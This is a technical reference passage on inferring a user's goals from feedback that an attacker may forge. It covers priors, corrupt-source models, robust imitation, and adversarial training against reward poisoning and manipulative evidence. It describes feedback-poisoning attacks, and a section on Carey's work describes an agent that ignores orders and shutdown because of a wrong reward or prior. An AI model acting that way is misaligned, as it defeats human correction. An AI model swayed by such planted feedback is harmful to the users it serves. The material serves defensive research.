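A designer with no records of earlier users might prefer simple goals to complicated ones. One way to measure a goal's complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes it. A simplicity prior halves a goal's probability for every extra bit.

A prior that favors short descriptions makes contrived goals hard to plant. If "cheap flights, except with airline X on Tuesdays" takes 40 more bits to describe than "cheap flights", it starts about a trillion times less likely. To make up the difference, an attacker would need 14 forged choices, each multiplying the contrived goal's relative odds by 7.39. But "fly with airline X" is about as short as "cheap flights", so the prior does little to stop an attacker from planting a simple goal.

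There is a deeper problem when the agent doesn't know how well people pursue their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair: a reward function, and a planner that turns rewards into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skills and biases. Suppose a user always books the cheapest flight. At least four pairs explain this:

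- The user wants to save money and always picks the best option.
- The user wants to spend money and always picks the worst option.
- The user wants nothing and follows a fixed habit.
- The user wants to do exactly what they do in each situation, and does it.

All four predict the same choices on every possible menu, so watching the user in new environments would not separate them. In fact, some planner makes any reward function fit any behaviour, since a planner can ignore the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that a simplicity prior does not solve the problem:

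1. Running a planner on its reward function produces the behaviour. The shortest description of the behaviour is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair that fits.
2. A few extra instructions turn a description of the behaviour into the pair with no goal, or the pair in which the person wants to do whatever they do. Both are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit.
3. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little length. The true goal and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.
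4. A realistic account of a person also has to specify their biases, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for chocolate or for wine. It is therefore probably longer than the pairs in step 2.

The extra minus signs in step 3 don't reliably favour the true goal. If they took ten bits, they would favour it by about 1,000 to 1, but the number of bits depends on the programming language and on how someone writes the description. For example, "Find the lowest price" is a very short description of a thrifty user. If the agent takes the price as the reward, the same phrase describes someone who wants high prices and is perfectly bad at getting them.

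Measuring simplicity differently does not help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains if the prior also penalises programs that run slowly. Requiring only the reward to be simple favours the planner-reward pair with no goal, and requiring only the planner to be simple favours the pair in which the person wants whatever they do. The harm could also be large, because whatever the agent does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the agent's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

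A user with goal F and a β of −2 would pick the cheap flight 88% of the time, exactly like a user with goal C (cheap flights) and a β of 2. The Boltzmann model avoids this ambiguity by assuming that β is positive. If β is actually negative, the inferred ranking of policies is reversed. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that an error in only the size of β leaves the ranking unchanged, given unlimited data.

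### Where the missing assumption can come from

Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. A realistic account of a person may be long but still be the shortest one that produces that person's behaviour. Similar reasoning would also seem to imply that scientists can't find the laws of physics, because someone could always move the complexity from the laws into the starting conditions.

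The comparison with physics is limited. Any version of a theory that predicts correctly is good enough for prediction, but an agent has to know which part of its account is the goal, because it will pursue that part and try to correct for the rest. The objection also does not affect step 3, and confusing a goal with its opposite is the most dangerous error.

People infer each other's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that an agent needs such assumptions too. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) illustrates what can go wrong without the right assumptions, using the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. An agent that blamed impatience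 instead of poor estimation might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the paper so that the student can write it again.

Shah and colleagues tested two ways to learn a person's biases from data. One starts by assuming that the person plans almost optimally and departs from that assumption where the behaviour requires it. The other learns how the person plans from tasks with known rewards, then uses this to infer their goals on other tasks. Both assume that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. Learning the biases improved accuracy somewhat, but replacing an exact planner with a neural network reduced it by more. At least with the planners available in 2019, assuming a slightly wrong model of the person therefore worked better than learning one.

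Economists make similar use of known rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a player serving in a match. If the reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise, researchers can infer the player's beliefs from their choices.

If an agent knows someone's biases, those biases can help it infer what the person values. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so the agent learns nothing about their values from the move. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the agent can tell which one they value more.

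Sometimes the agent can also look at how a decision was made. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and decides to stay in against Bob. She may want his money and think her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and infer from his confidence that his cards are better. If Alice were a program, her code would show whether she estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided the names in the code were accurate. An agent could use this method on feedback from another program, but rarely on feedback from a person.

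The same ambiguity arises when the agent doubts a source's honesty. A source that always reports the opposite of what the principal wants gives the same feedback as an honest source whose principal has the opposite goal. If the agent thinks honest and reversed reports are equally likely whatever the goal, no number of choices will change the odds it assigns to F. Tasks with known goals can reveal incompetence, but they are less reliable for detecting lies, because a dishonest source that recognises them can answer truthfully there and lie elsewhere. The agent therefore needs some reason other than the feedback to trust the source.

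### Centring the prior on the instruction

Instructions are one such starting point, if the designer knows that they come from the principal. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a stated reward function as evidence about the true one. They assume that its author chose it because it led to good behaviour in the situations they had in mind:

P(instruction if goal) is proportional to exp(β × value of the resulting behaviour in those situations)

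The goal determines the value, and β measures how good the author is at writing instructions. The agent then applies Bayes' rule and uses the result as the prior for later feedback.

Suppose the user says "Prefer cheap flights" when they could have said "Prefer fast flights". They are thinking of short trips with one cheap flight and one fast flight, and β for instructions is 5. Following the instruction on such a trip is worth 1 under goal C and 0 under F, so a user with goal C is e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely to give it as a user with goal F. The odds against F rise from 9:1 to about 1,300:1. An attacker now needs four forged choices instead of two, and this extra protection applies to a goal the user has expressed.

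None of those short trips involved a night in an airport. Users who hate overnight stops and users who don't mind them would have given the same instruction, so the instruction doesn't change the odds between them. An agent that took it literally would book a cheap flight with an overnight stop as soon as one appeared, whereas this agent would still be unsure. If it began with even odds, a single forged choice could persuade it that the user doesn't mind overnight stops, so the attacker's easiest target is whatever the author didn't think about.

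Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a simulated world called Lavaland. The designer wrote rewards for reaching a target over dirt and grass, but the test maps also contained lava. A robot that followed the rewards as written often crossed the lava. A robot that used inverse reward design and planned for the worst plausible goal mostly avoided it, even in a harder version where its data didn't identify lava as a separate type of ground.

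In another version, two sensors gave matching readings of the ground in training, but during the test one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The robot could not tell which sensor's readings the designer had meant to base the reward on, so it went to a target that both sensors identified. That caution would also help against an attacker who can fool only one sensor.

One approximation suggests a way to choose β. The agent works out what the instruction would have made it do in the original situations, then learns as if it had seen β demonstrations of that behaviour. A designer who thinks an instruction is worth about five good demonstrations can set β to 5.

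One drawback of the method is that the cautious robot also avoids good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. The model also assumes that designers make independent errors, so it would misread someone who always forgets the same thing. Finally, the agent needs to know the context. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists what the method takes as known: the stated reward, the alternatives the designer could have written and the behaviour each would produce. An attacker who falsified the agent's record of that context could change how the agent interprets a genuine instruction.

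### Ruling some goals out

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an agent may act on an unlikely goal if the possible gain is large enough. Suppose the booking agent gives a probability of 0.999 to goal C, under which a cheap flight is worth 1, and 0.001 to a goal under which a first-class ticket is worth 2,000. The first-class ticket has an expected value of 2 and the cheap flight about 1, so the agent books first class. The designer can prevent this by scoring every goal on the same bounded scale, or by giving the second goal a probability of zero.

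Zero is the only prior that no amount of feedback can overturn, because multiplying zero by any likelihood ratio still gives zero. Excluding goals can also make inference more reliable. Skalse and Abate prove that with common models of behaviour, a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can, in the worst case, lead the agent to infer a goal almost unrelated to the true one. The proof relies on pairs of goals that look alike under one discount factor and very different under another. Excluding such goals might avoid the problem, but only if the true goal is kept.

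If the designer mistakenly excludes the true goal from the prior, honest feedback can't restore it. With F excluded, a user could pick ten fast flights in a row and the agent would treat all ten as slips, even though the chance of ten such slips under goal C is less than one in a billion.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an error like this can make an agent ignore orders. In the paper's example game, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. A safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that the agent's reward function contains a sign error, which makes the harmful outcome look worth 54. An agent with the error takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because it rates that action above the safe one in either case. Adding a shutdown option worth 0 doesn't change this. The harmful outcome occurs in only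 5% of games, but no strategy for giving orders can earn the person a positive reward on average.

Carey notes that a wrong prior could cause the same problem. An agent that has the correct reward function but assigns zero probability to the harmful case would value the risky action at 2 and ignore every order against it. A very small probability is enough to change this. Suppose the agent gives the harmful case a probability of one in a thousand and assumes that the person chooses an order at random 1% of the time. One order to take the safe action then raises the probability of the harmful case to 17% and lowers the value of the risky action to about −6.6, so the agent obeys.

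Keeping an unlikely goal on the list usually has little downside, for the same reason that strong priors give limited protection. Even if the odds against a goal start at a million to one, seven consistent choices are enough to make it the more likely one. Designers should therefore exclude only goals that no legitimate principal could have, such as disabling the agent's own off switch, and give small positive probabilities to goals that are merely unusual.

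Another option is to keep safety rules out of the inferred goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can make an agent reliably accept correction in all the environments the paper considers, including some where the agent can rewrite its own rewards. The paper's design uses separate safety rewards that always take priority over the task reward. False feedback about flights could then change which flight the agent books, but not whether it accepts shutdown, as long as that feedback cannot alter the safety rewards.

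### Measuring and setting a language model's prior

A language model has no table of prior probabilities for a designer to edit, and what it says about its prior is unreliable. In Arcanjo and colleagues' experiments on travellers' preferences, the ranges a language model stated were far too narrow. A designer can instead give the model different numbers of examples, measure how its behaviour changes, and infer the prior that best explains the results.

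Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues checked this method in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024), using small models whose training data came equally from five artificial sources. The priors they estimated from behaviour were noisy but roughly equal, as they should have been. Further training on one source shifted the prior towards it, but the shift took more training in larger models.

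A comparison of Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful behaviour found that the training reduced the prior probability of harmful behaviour, but not how readily the model picked it up again from examples. The training therefore worked like a stronger prior against harmful behaviour, which enough examples can overcome, rather than ruling it out.

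Bigelow and colleagues estimated a prior in a similar way, as the constant b in their formula for the log odds of a persona. Activation steering can shift that constant without retraining, but it requires access to the model's activations and had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct. Their formula suggests that a stronger prior protects these models more than it would a plain Bayesian learner, because later examples count for less. Honest users with unusual goals would also have to give more examples to overcome a stronger prior.

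Both studies measured priors over personas or simple patterns, not over what a principal wants. To measure that, a designer could give the agent zero, one, two, four and eight pieces of consistent feedback, ask it each time which of two goals its user is more likely to have, and fit the same kind of curve. The agent's bookings would be a poorer measure because they can stay the same while its beliefs change. The designer should run the whole series before and after any safety training, because a test with no feedback would show a lower starting probability but not how quickly feedback can raise it again.

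## Modelling feedback that may be false

With a strong prior, an attacker has to forge only a few more choices, because the likelihoods still treat every choice as the user's own. A designer can also change the likelihoods to allow for false feedback. But likelihoods model how the source of the feedback behaves, and mistakes in that model can lead an agent to infer the wrong goal even when nobody lies.

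### How wrong the model of the source can be

Skalse and Abate define how much misspecification an agent can tolerate. The agent assumes that a function f turns the source's reward function into its policy, while the source really follows g. If the true goal is R, the agent sees the behaviour g(R) and infers some goal R′ for which f(R′) is the same behaviour. The assumed model is ε-robust to g if four conditions hold:

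1. Whenever f(R′) = g(R), the distance between R′ and R is at most ε.
2. Whenever f(R′) = f(R), the distance is also at most ε, so the agent would do well if its model were right.
3. Every behaviour that g can produce is one that f can produce too.
4. f and g are different.

The distance is 0 if two goals rank all policies in the same order, and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. To compute it, Skalse and Abate first remove differences that cannot affect this ranking, such as potential shaping. They then rescale each reward function to length 1 and take half the straight-line distance between the two. If a menu has one cheap flight and one fast one, the distance between goals C (cheap flights) and F (fast flights) is 1.

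They prove that a mistake in the Boltzmann model is harmless exactly when the source behaves like a Boltzmann-rational person whose goal is within ε of the true one. An error in only the size of β is therefore harmless. Outside the simplest tasks, a model in which people always choose optimally is not robust to any mistake when ε is small, because optimal behaviour is compatible with too many goals even if the model is right.

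A model that predicts behaviour almost perfectly can still lead to the wrong goal. Skalse and Abate prove that small errors in predicting behaviour are safe only if very different goals always produce clearly different behaviour. No continuous model, including the Boltzmann model, has this property when the goal could be any reward function. Suppose two users have opposite preferences between two flights, and each values their preferred flight only 0.01 more than the other. With β at 2, one user picks the fast flight 50.5% of the time and the other picks it 49.5% of the time, so an error of one percentage point is enough to mistake one user for the other.

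A short list of goals can avoid this problem. If the only candidates are C and F, and the right flight is worth 1, the model predicts fast choices 12% of the time under one goal and 88% under the other, so a small error cannot make the agent mistake one for the other. A designer should therefore compare the predicted behaviour for every pair of goals that would lead the agent to act differently. If the predictions are close, the agent should treat both goals as compatible with the same feedback.

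Small errors about the world can be as damaging as small errors in the discount factor. In the careful refund shop, a clerk's behaviour shows that paying without checking is worth about 0 on average. Suppose the agent thinks that 70% of requests are correct. The behaviour then fits a goal that gives −3,000 for paying a correct request unchecked and +7,000 for paying a wrong one, because 0.7 × 3,000 = 0.3 × 7,000. But if the real share is 69%, paying without checking is worth +100 under that goal, far more than the 8 for checking first.

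Limiting the size of rewards prevents this. If every reward must lie between −21 and +21, an error of one percentage point in the share of correct requests can change an average by at most 0.42. The theorems describe the worst case and do not show that ordinary goals mislead an agent this badly. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of people caused large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced them.

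An agent can sometimes learn what the source believes about the world. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) infer a demonstrator's reward function together with the demonstrator's beliefs about the effects of actions. Their method outperformed other leading ones on simulated robots when the agent could learn only from a fixed set of recordings. The demonstrators were sincere, so this shows robustness to limited data and mistaken beliefs but not to deception.

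Forged feedback is a more extreme case of misspecification. Suppose an attacker picks the fast flight 88% of the time, whatever the user wants. If the user's goal is C, the agent still sees the behaviour it expects under F, so it infers a goal at the maximum distance from the true one. To prevent this, the model has to include the possibility that the feedback does not depend on the user's goal. Adjusting the size of β would not help.

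### Random errors and corrupt sources

A designer can apply this possibility to each choice separately or to the source as a whole. The difference matters a great deal in the booking example, where the prior odds are 9 to 1 against F.

Suppose the agent assumes that each choice has an independent 20% chance of being random. The probability of a fast choice is then 0.8 × 0.881 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.805 under F and 0.195 under C. The likelihood ratio of one fast choice falls from 7.39 to 4.12, but two forged choices still multiply the odds by 17, which is enough to overcome the prior. On a two-flight menu, this assumption is equivalent to lowering β from 2 to 1.42. It weakens the evidence from honest choices as much as from forged ones, so over many choices the attacker still needs to forge about 43% of the feedback.

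Now suppose instead that the whole source has a probability ρ = 0.1 of being corrupt, and that a corrupt source always picks the fast flight. After n fast choices in a row, the combined ratio is

(0.9 × 0.881ⁿ + 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.119ⁿ + 0.1)

The ratio is 4.3 after one choice and peaks at about 7.1 after two. It then falls towards 1, because a real user with goal F would eventually pick a cheap flight by mistake. The ratio never reaches 9, so an unbroken run of fast choices never makes F the more probable goal.

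The table shows the probability of F after a run of forged fast choices. It includes a third possibility, in which a corrupt source picks at random.

| What the agent assumes | 1 choice | 2 choices | 3 choices | 10 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every choice comes from the user | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.98 | Over 0.99 |
| Each choice has a 20% chance of being random | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.89 | Over 0.99 |
| The source has a 10% chance of always picking at random | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.83 | Over 0.99 |
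| The source has a 10% chance of always picking the fast flight | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found the same rise and fall in other settings. In one example, witnesses at a police line-up pick a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, but if the line-up is biased, they pick the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. Guilt and innocence start out equally likely. If even 1% of line-ups are biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. If one in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a court acquitted a defendant whom all the judges found guilty.

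### A ceiling on the evidence from one source

The ceiling below is this reference's own derivation. Let L_F and L_C be the probabilities that an honest source would produce all the observed feedback under F and under C. Let A be the probability that a corrupt source would produce it, and assume that A is the same under both goals. The combined ratio is then

[(1 − ρ) × L_F + ρ × A] ÷ [(1 − ρ) × L_C + ρ × A]

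Suppose that A is at least as large as L_F. The top of the fraction is then at most (1 − ρ) × A + ρ × A = A. The bottom is at least ρ × A, because the other term cannot be negative. The ratio is therefore at most A ÷ (ρ × A) = 1/ρ, so the source cannot multiply the odds of F by more than this, however much feedback it sends.

The ceiling depends on modelling the corrupt source as deliberate. A source that picks at random would choose the fast flight ten times in a row with a probability of about 0.001, compared with 0.28 for an honest user with goal F. If the agent assumes that a corrupt source picks at random, A is much smaller than L_F, and a long run of fast choices convinces the agent that the source is honest. The ceiling also requires the corrupt source's behaviour to be independent of the truth. Gunn and colleagues point out that if a faulty test's results still depend slightly on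 the truth, enough of them will restore confidence.

Even a deliberate source can evade a model that is too simple. If the agent assumes that a corrupt source always picks the fast flight, an attacker can forge three fast choices and then a cheap one. Under that assumption, a corrupt source could not have made the cheap choice, so the agent treats all four choices as genuine. The cheap choice raises the probability of F from 0.44 to 0.86, even though on its own it is evidence against F.

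It is safer to assume that a corrupt source imitates an honest user with goal F, including the slips, so that A always equals L_F. The ceiling then holds for every sequence of choices. But with ρ at 0.1 the ceiling is 10, slightly above the prior odds of 9, so three forged fast choices raise the probability of F to 0.52. To guarantee that one source cannot make F the more probable goal, the designer has to set ρ to at least 1/9. With ρ at 0.15, the probability of F stays below 0.43.

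The same limit applies to an honest user. Someone who really wants fast flights, as one user in ten does in the running example, makes the same choices as the imitator, so the agent never gives F a probability above 0.43 and keeps booking cheap flights. Because the feedback is identical, no calculation can make the agent trust only the honest user.

Only evidence from another source can distinguish the two. If the sources are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. In the simple model with ρ = 0.1, one fast choice from each of two sources multiplies the odds by 4.31 × 4.31 = 18.6 and raises the probability of F to 0.67. A user could therefore choose a flight in the app and confirm the preference by phone, but an attacker who controlled both channels could do the same.

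The ceiling for several sources is one divided by the probability that all of them are corrupt. For two independent sources, each with ρ = 0.1, the ceiling is 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100. If one stolen password gives access to both the user's email and their travel account, the probability that both are corrupt is close to 0.1, so the ceiling is close to 10. Designers should therefore count channels as one source if whoever controls one is likely to control the others.

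A realistic ρ may be much lower than 0.1. If one account in 1,000 is corrupt, the ceiling is 1,000, which gives little protection when the prior odds against F are only 9 to 1. The ceiling is more useful when very few users have goal F. Without the ceiling, prior odds of 9,999 to 1 against F would delay an attacker by only a few choices. With ρ at 0.001 and an imitating source, no amount of feedback from the attacker's account alone can overcome those odds.

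An attacker can also take over an account that started out honest. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of at least ρ to a takeover at the time it happened, and the attacker then imitates a user with goal F. By the same argument, the later feedback can multiply the odds in favour of F by at most 1/ρ, while the earlier feedback keeps its full weight. After twenty honest choices, the average log odds against F are 32.7, and multiplying the odds in favour of F by 1,000 would lower that only by 6.9, to 25.8. But the same limit applies to a user whose tastes have changed, who would have to prove it through another source.

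### Finding the unreliable part of a record

An agent can estimate which actions to trust instead of fixing the chance of an error in advance. *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) does this for records in which most actions are reliable and a few are badly wrong. Its example is taxi data, where most drivers take efficient routes but some are new to the job or make detours to charge passengers more.

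Each action has its own reliability, α, between 0 and 1, which multiplies the values in the Boltzmann formula. An action counts fully if α is 1, and is treated as a random choice with no effect on the inferred goal if α is 0. In the booking example, this replaces β with 2α for each choice. Zheng and colleagues set α = exp(−x²) and give x a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at 0 and long tails. The peak makes most actions almost fully reliable, and the tails allow a few to be very unreliable.

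The program starts with a guess at the reward function and uses it to estimate how reliable each action is. It then re-estimates the reward function, giving less weight to the unreliable actions, and repeats both steps until the results settle. On artificial data and real vehicle routes, the program recovered rewards significantly more accurately than earlier methods and identified errors in the records.

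The method finds actions that disagree with the rest, so it needs genuine actions to compare the false ones against. Two forged fast choices stand out if the booking agent has also seen twenty cheap ones, but if it has seen only the forgeries, they agree with each other and look reliable. Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, criticise the method for handling only about 10% random noise and no structured adversarial behaviour.

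Hussein and colleagues assign weights to whole demonstrations instead. Their program copies behaviour without inferring a goal, and it reduces the weight of demonstrations that make the learned behaviour less predictable. In a small grid world, it gave two correct demonstrations equal weight and an adversarial one no weight. When adversarial demonstrations outnumbered correct ones in two standard control tasks, the program and the methods they compared it with learned near-random behaviour.

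Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, also train a policy to copy recorded behaviour, but they prove a guarantee against an attacker who can change any fixed share of the recorded actions below half. Their method randomly divides the record into small batches, measures how badly a candidate policy fits each one, and uses the median result instead of the average. The batches are small enough that, on average, there is at most one corrupted action for every three batches. Most batches therefore contain none, and a few extreme values cannot move the median far. On a simulated hopping robot, the method's performance barely changed when the attacker corrupted up to 20% of the record, while ordinary copying failed badly.

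These methods suit a long record of mostly honest feedback. They offer little protection to a new user's agent, whose first few pieces of feedback may all come from the attacker. The agent then needs outside information about how likely the source is to be corrupt.

### Training an agent against attackers

An agent can also learn to interpret corrupted feedback by practising on it. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) starts from a decision-pretrained transformer, a small neural network with the same kind of architecture as a language model. The network has learned from many tasks to predict the best action from a record of past actions and rewards, and it learns new tasks in-context.

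In the main experiment, the agent chooses among five arms for 500 steps. Each arm's average reward is a random number between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent has a 40% chance of seeing a reward altered by an attacker, and otherwise sees the true one. The attacker adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each arm and is penalised if the changes are too large overall. It tries to minimise the agent's true reward, without trying to steer it towards a particular arm.

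Training uses 200 tasks in parallel, each with its own attacker, and repeats these steps for 20 rounds:

1. The agent plays every task and sees the partly false rewards.
2. Each attacker sees the true rewards and adjusts its changes to make the agent do worse.
3. The agent learns to predict the truly best arm from the corrupted record, using correct answers supplied by the researchers.

Sasnauskas and colleagues then tested the agent on attackers it had not trained against. The table shows total regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167. In each case, the attacker had trained against the method it attacked.

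| Method | Regret under attack | Regret without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with adversarial training | 24.2 | 13.0 |
| Same transformer without it | 59.4 | 11.5 |
| Robust UCB, which ignores each arm's highest and lowest rewards | 82.5 | 15.8 |
| Standard UCB | 88.1 | 16.0 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 92.5 | 10.2 |
| Thompson sampling, which picks each arm as often as it is likely to be best | 94.3 | 8.7 |

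Adversarial training greatly reduced the damage from attacks but slightly worsened performance when nobody attacked. The researchers compared the transformer with two robust methods, which they had tuned to work better than the originals. But the comparison favours the transformer, because it had trained on the same family of tasks. Sasnauskas and colleagues give this as one reason for its success, since learning which rewards are plausible makes implausible changes ineffective. They also suggest that it learns to correct for the attack when it updates its beliefs. In effect, training gives it both a prior and a model of the corrupt source.

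The resistance carried over to stronger attacks of the same kind. An agent trained against attackers whose changes were limited to an overall size of 1 had a regret of 34.9 when the limit was 5, compared with 58.7 for the transformer without adversarial training. The resistance did not carry over to attackers that adapt to what the agent does. Against these, an agent trained on fixed attacks had about the same regret as robust UCB (88.1 and 85.1).

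Training against adaptive attackers reduced that figure to 37.1. However, the resulting agent had higher regret than the agent trained on fixed attacks, both without an attack (21.3 versus 13.8) and under fixed attacks (38.0 versus 22.8). The designer therefore has to decide which attackers to expect. The main adversarially trained agent was also weak against random attacks, with a regret of 38.7, slightly worse than the 34.2 for Thompson sampling.

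The method was also useful when actions had lasting effects. In a small grid with two hidden targets, one worth twice as much as the other, the adversarially trained agent collected an average reward of 242 under attack, compared with 144 for the version without that training. Without an attack, the adversarially trained agent collected 267, about 13% less than the other version's 307.

The biggest obstacle to using this method for goal inference is that training requires correct answers. Replacing 30% of them with the second-best arm raised regret under attack from 24.2 to 41.2. Training an agent to infer users' goals would require many examples in which the true goal is known, along with realistic forged feedback. Simulated users can provide such examples, but the agent will then learn the simulator's assumptions about how people choose.

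### Language models and manipulated evidence

Training can also make language-model agents more resistant to misleading information. COBALT did this for coding agents by including wrong tests in their training. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that advise people on money, shopping and other decisions. In each task, the model is given the user's constraints and preferences, evidence from authorised sources, and manipulative material such as made-up endorsements or false urgency. The correct decision is the one the authorised evidence supports.

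For each task, the training method samples several answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A correct decision scores 1 if all its reasons rest on authorised evidence and 0.5 if it has no such support. A wrong decision scores between −1 and −0.5. The table shows the share of correct decisions, including when the model was only prompted to reason about loyalty to the user.

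| Model | Before training | With the prompt alone | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.7% | 73.2% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% | 64.1% | 71.3% |
| Marin-8B | 51.6% | 54.4% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.1% | 82.6% | Not trained |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 87.4% | Not trained |

Training helped all three small models, but for Qwen3-4B the prompt alone worked better, so a prompt is worth trying first. The prompt slightly lowered the scores of the two stronger models. General ability did not reliably help models resist manipulation. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics instead, it got better at mathematics but made worse decisions under manipulation.

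After training, the models' stated reasons were based on authorised evidence much more often, with scores of 91% to 99%. Part of this gain came from the models giving fewer reasons. In the main remaining failure, a model ignored the fabricated claims but drew the wrong conclusion from the genuine evidence.

The manipulative material did not change in response to the model. In the experiments by Sasnauskas and colleagues, training on fixed attacks gave almost no protection against adaptive ones, so these gains may not hold against an attacker who can change tactics. The tasks also specify the user's preferences explicitly, so they mostly test whether false claims change the model's beliefs about facts. An agent that has to infer those preferences would need training examples in which the false material concerns what the user wants.

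The scoring also trains a model to rely on authorised evidence whether or not the other material is true. This has a similar drawback to the ceiling on a single source. If a stranger correctly warns that a product is dangerous, a model trained this way may ignore the warning until an authorised source confirms it.

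## Acting on an uncertain goal and limiting what may change it

Even with a good model of false feedback, an agent is often unsure of its goal when it has to act. How sure it needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

Suppose the booking agent can buy a fast, non-refundable ticket instead of a cheap one. Compared with the cheap flight, the purchase gains 1 if the user's goal is F (fast flights) and loses L if it is C (cheap flights). It is worthwhile on average if

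P(F) × 1 > P(C) × L

Dividing both sides by P(C) shows that the odds of F have to exceed L, which is 5 here. Two forged choices of a fast flight raise those odds from 1/9 to 6.07, so the agent buys the ticket.

A cap on how far the source can shift the odds prevents this. With the cap of 10 for a source that has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the odds never exceed 10/9, or 1.11, so no feedback from that source can justify the purchase. It could do so only if the cap were above 45. A designer can calculate this threshold in advance for any action by multiplying the action's possible loss by the prior odds against the goal that favours it.

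### Averages, worst cases and a blend

With more than two options, the agent needs a rule for choosing among them. The table adds a flight that suits both goals moderately well.

| Option | Value under C | Value under F |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, slow flight | 1 | 0 |
| Middling flight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fast, non-refundable ticket | −4 | 1 |

The rule the booking agent has followed so far is to maximise expected reward:

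maximise the sum of P(goal) × value of the action under that goal

With F at 0.10, the cheap flight is worth 0.9, well above any alternative. If the probabilities are right, no other rule does better on average, but every forged choice shifts the average.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, plan for the worst compatible goal instead:

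minimise, over actions, the largest loss under any compatible goal

The loss is how much less the action earns than the best action for that goal. Choosing the cheap flight can lose 1, the fast ticket 5 and the middling flight only 0.5, so this rule picks the middling flight. Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest loss that an agent can guarantee the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the task. If this loss is too large, the agent needs more feedback or has to accept a weaker guarantee. They point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary compatible reward function and act as if it were true, without estimating the loss that could result.

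Their experiment estimates how strongly a simulated person, Alice, prefers one way of driving down a road to another. After six pieces of feedback, the goals still compatible with that feedback put the strength of her preference anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.20, can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an estimate based on an arbitrary compatible goal could be wrong by 1.64. The true value was 0.39. This is a small illustration, and the algorithm only compares two given policies, so it does not yet show how well the rule works for planning.

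The worst-case rule uses no probabilities, so forged feedback that only changes how likely each goal seems has no effect on it. But Lazzati and Metelli treat each piece of feedback as a constraint that rules out goals. One forged comparison could rule out the true goal, and the guarantee would no longer apply to that goal.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the average with the bad cases:

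maximise λ × average value + (1 − λ) × average value in the worst cases

The designer chooses a value of λ between 0 and 1 and how much of the probability counts as the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Setting λ to 1 gives the expected-reward rule. The problem is a linear program that a laptop can solve for thousands of states in a few hundred seconds.

In one example, a factory can replace ageing machine parts at a known typical cost or leave them, which is usually cheap but occasionally disastrous. The best policy never replaced a part when λ was 1, while at 0 it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes replaced them earlier. Settings in between lowered the average value slightly but made the results in the bad cases much better.

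In another example, a demonstrator walks only on white squares, and the agent starts where the shortest route crosses red ones. An agent that averages over the possible goals walks straight across the red squares. A version of the blend that scores each policy against the demonstrator's performance avoids red when λ is low. That version would be risky if an attacker might have supplied the demonstration, because the forged route would become the standard for safe behaviour.

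The next table shows what the agent books under each rule as an attacker forges fast choices. The blend uses a λ of 0.6 and the worst 5%.

| Forged choices | Probability of F | Expected reward | Blend | Worst compatible goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | Cheap | Cheap | Middling |
| 1 | 0.45 | Cheap | Middling | Middling |
| 2 | 0.86 | Middling | Middling | Middling |
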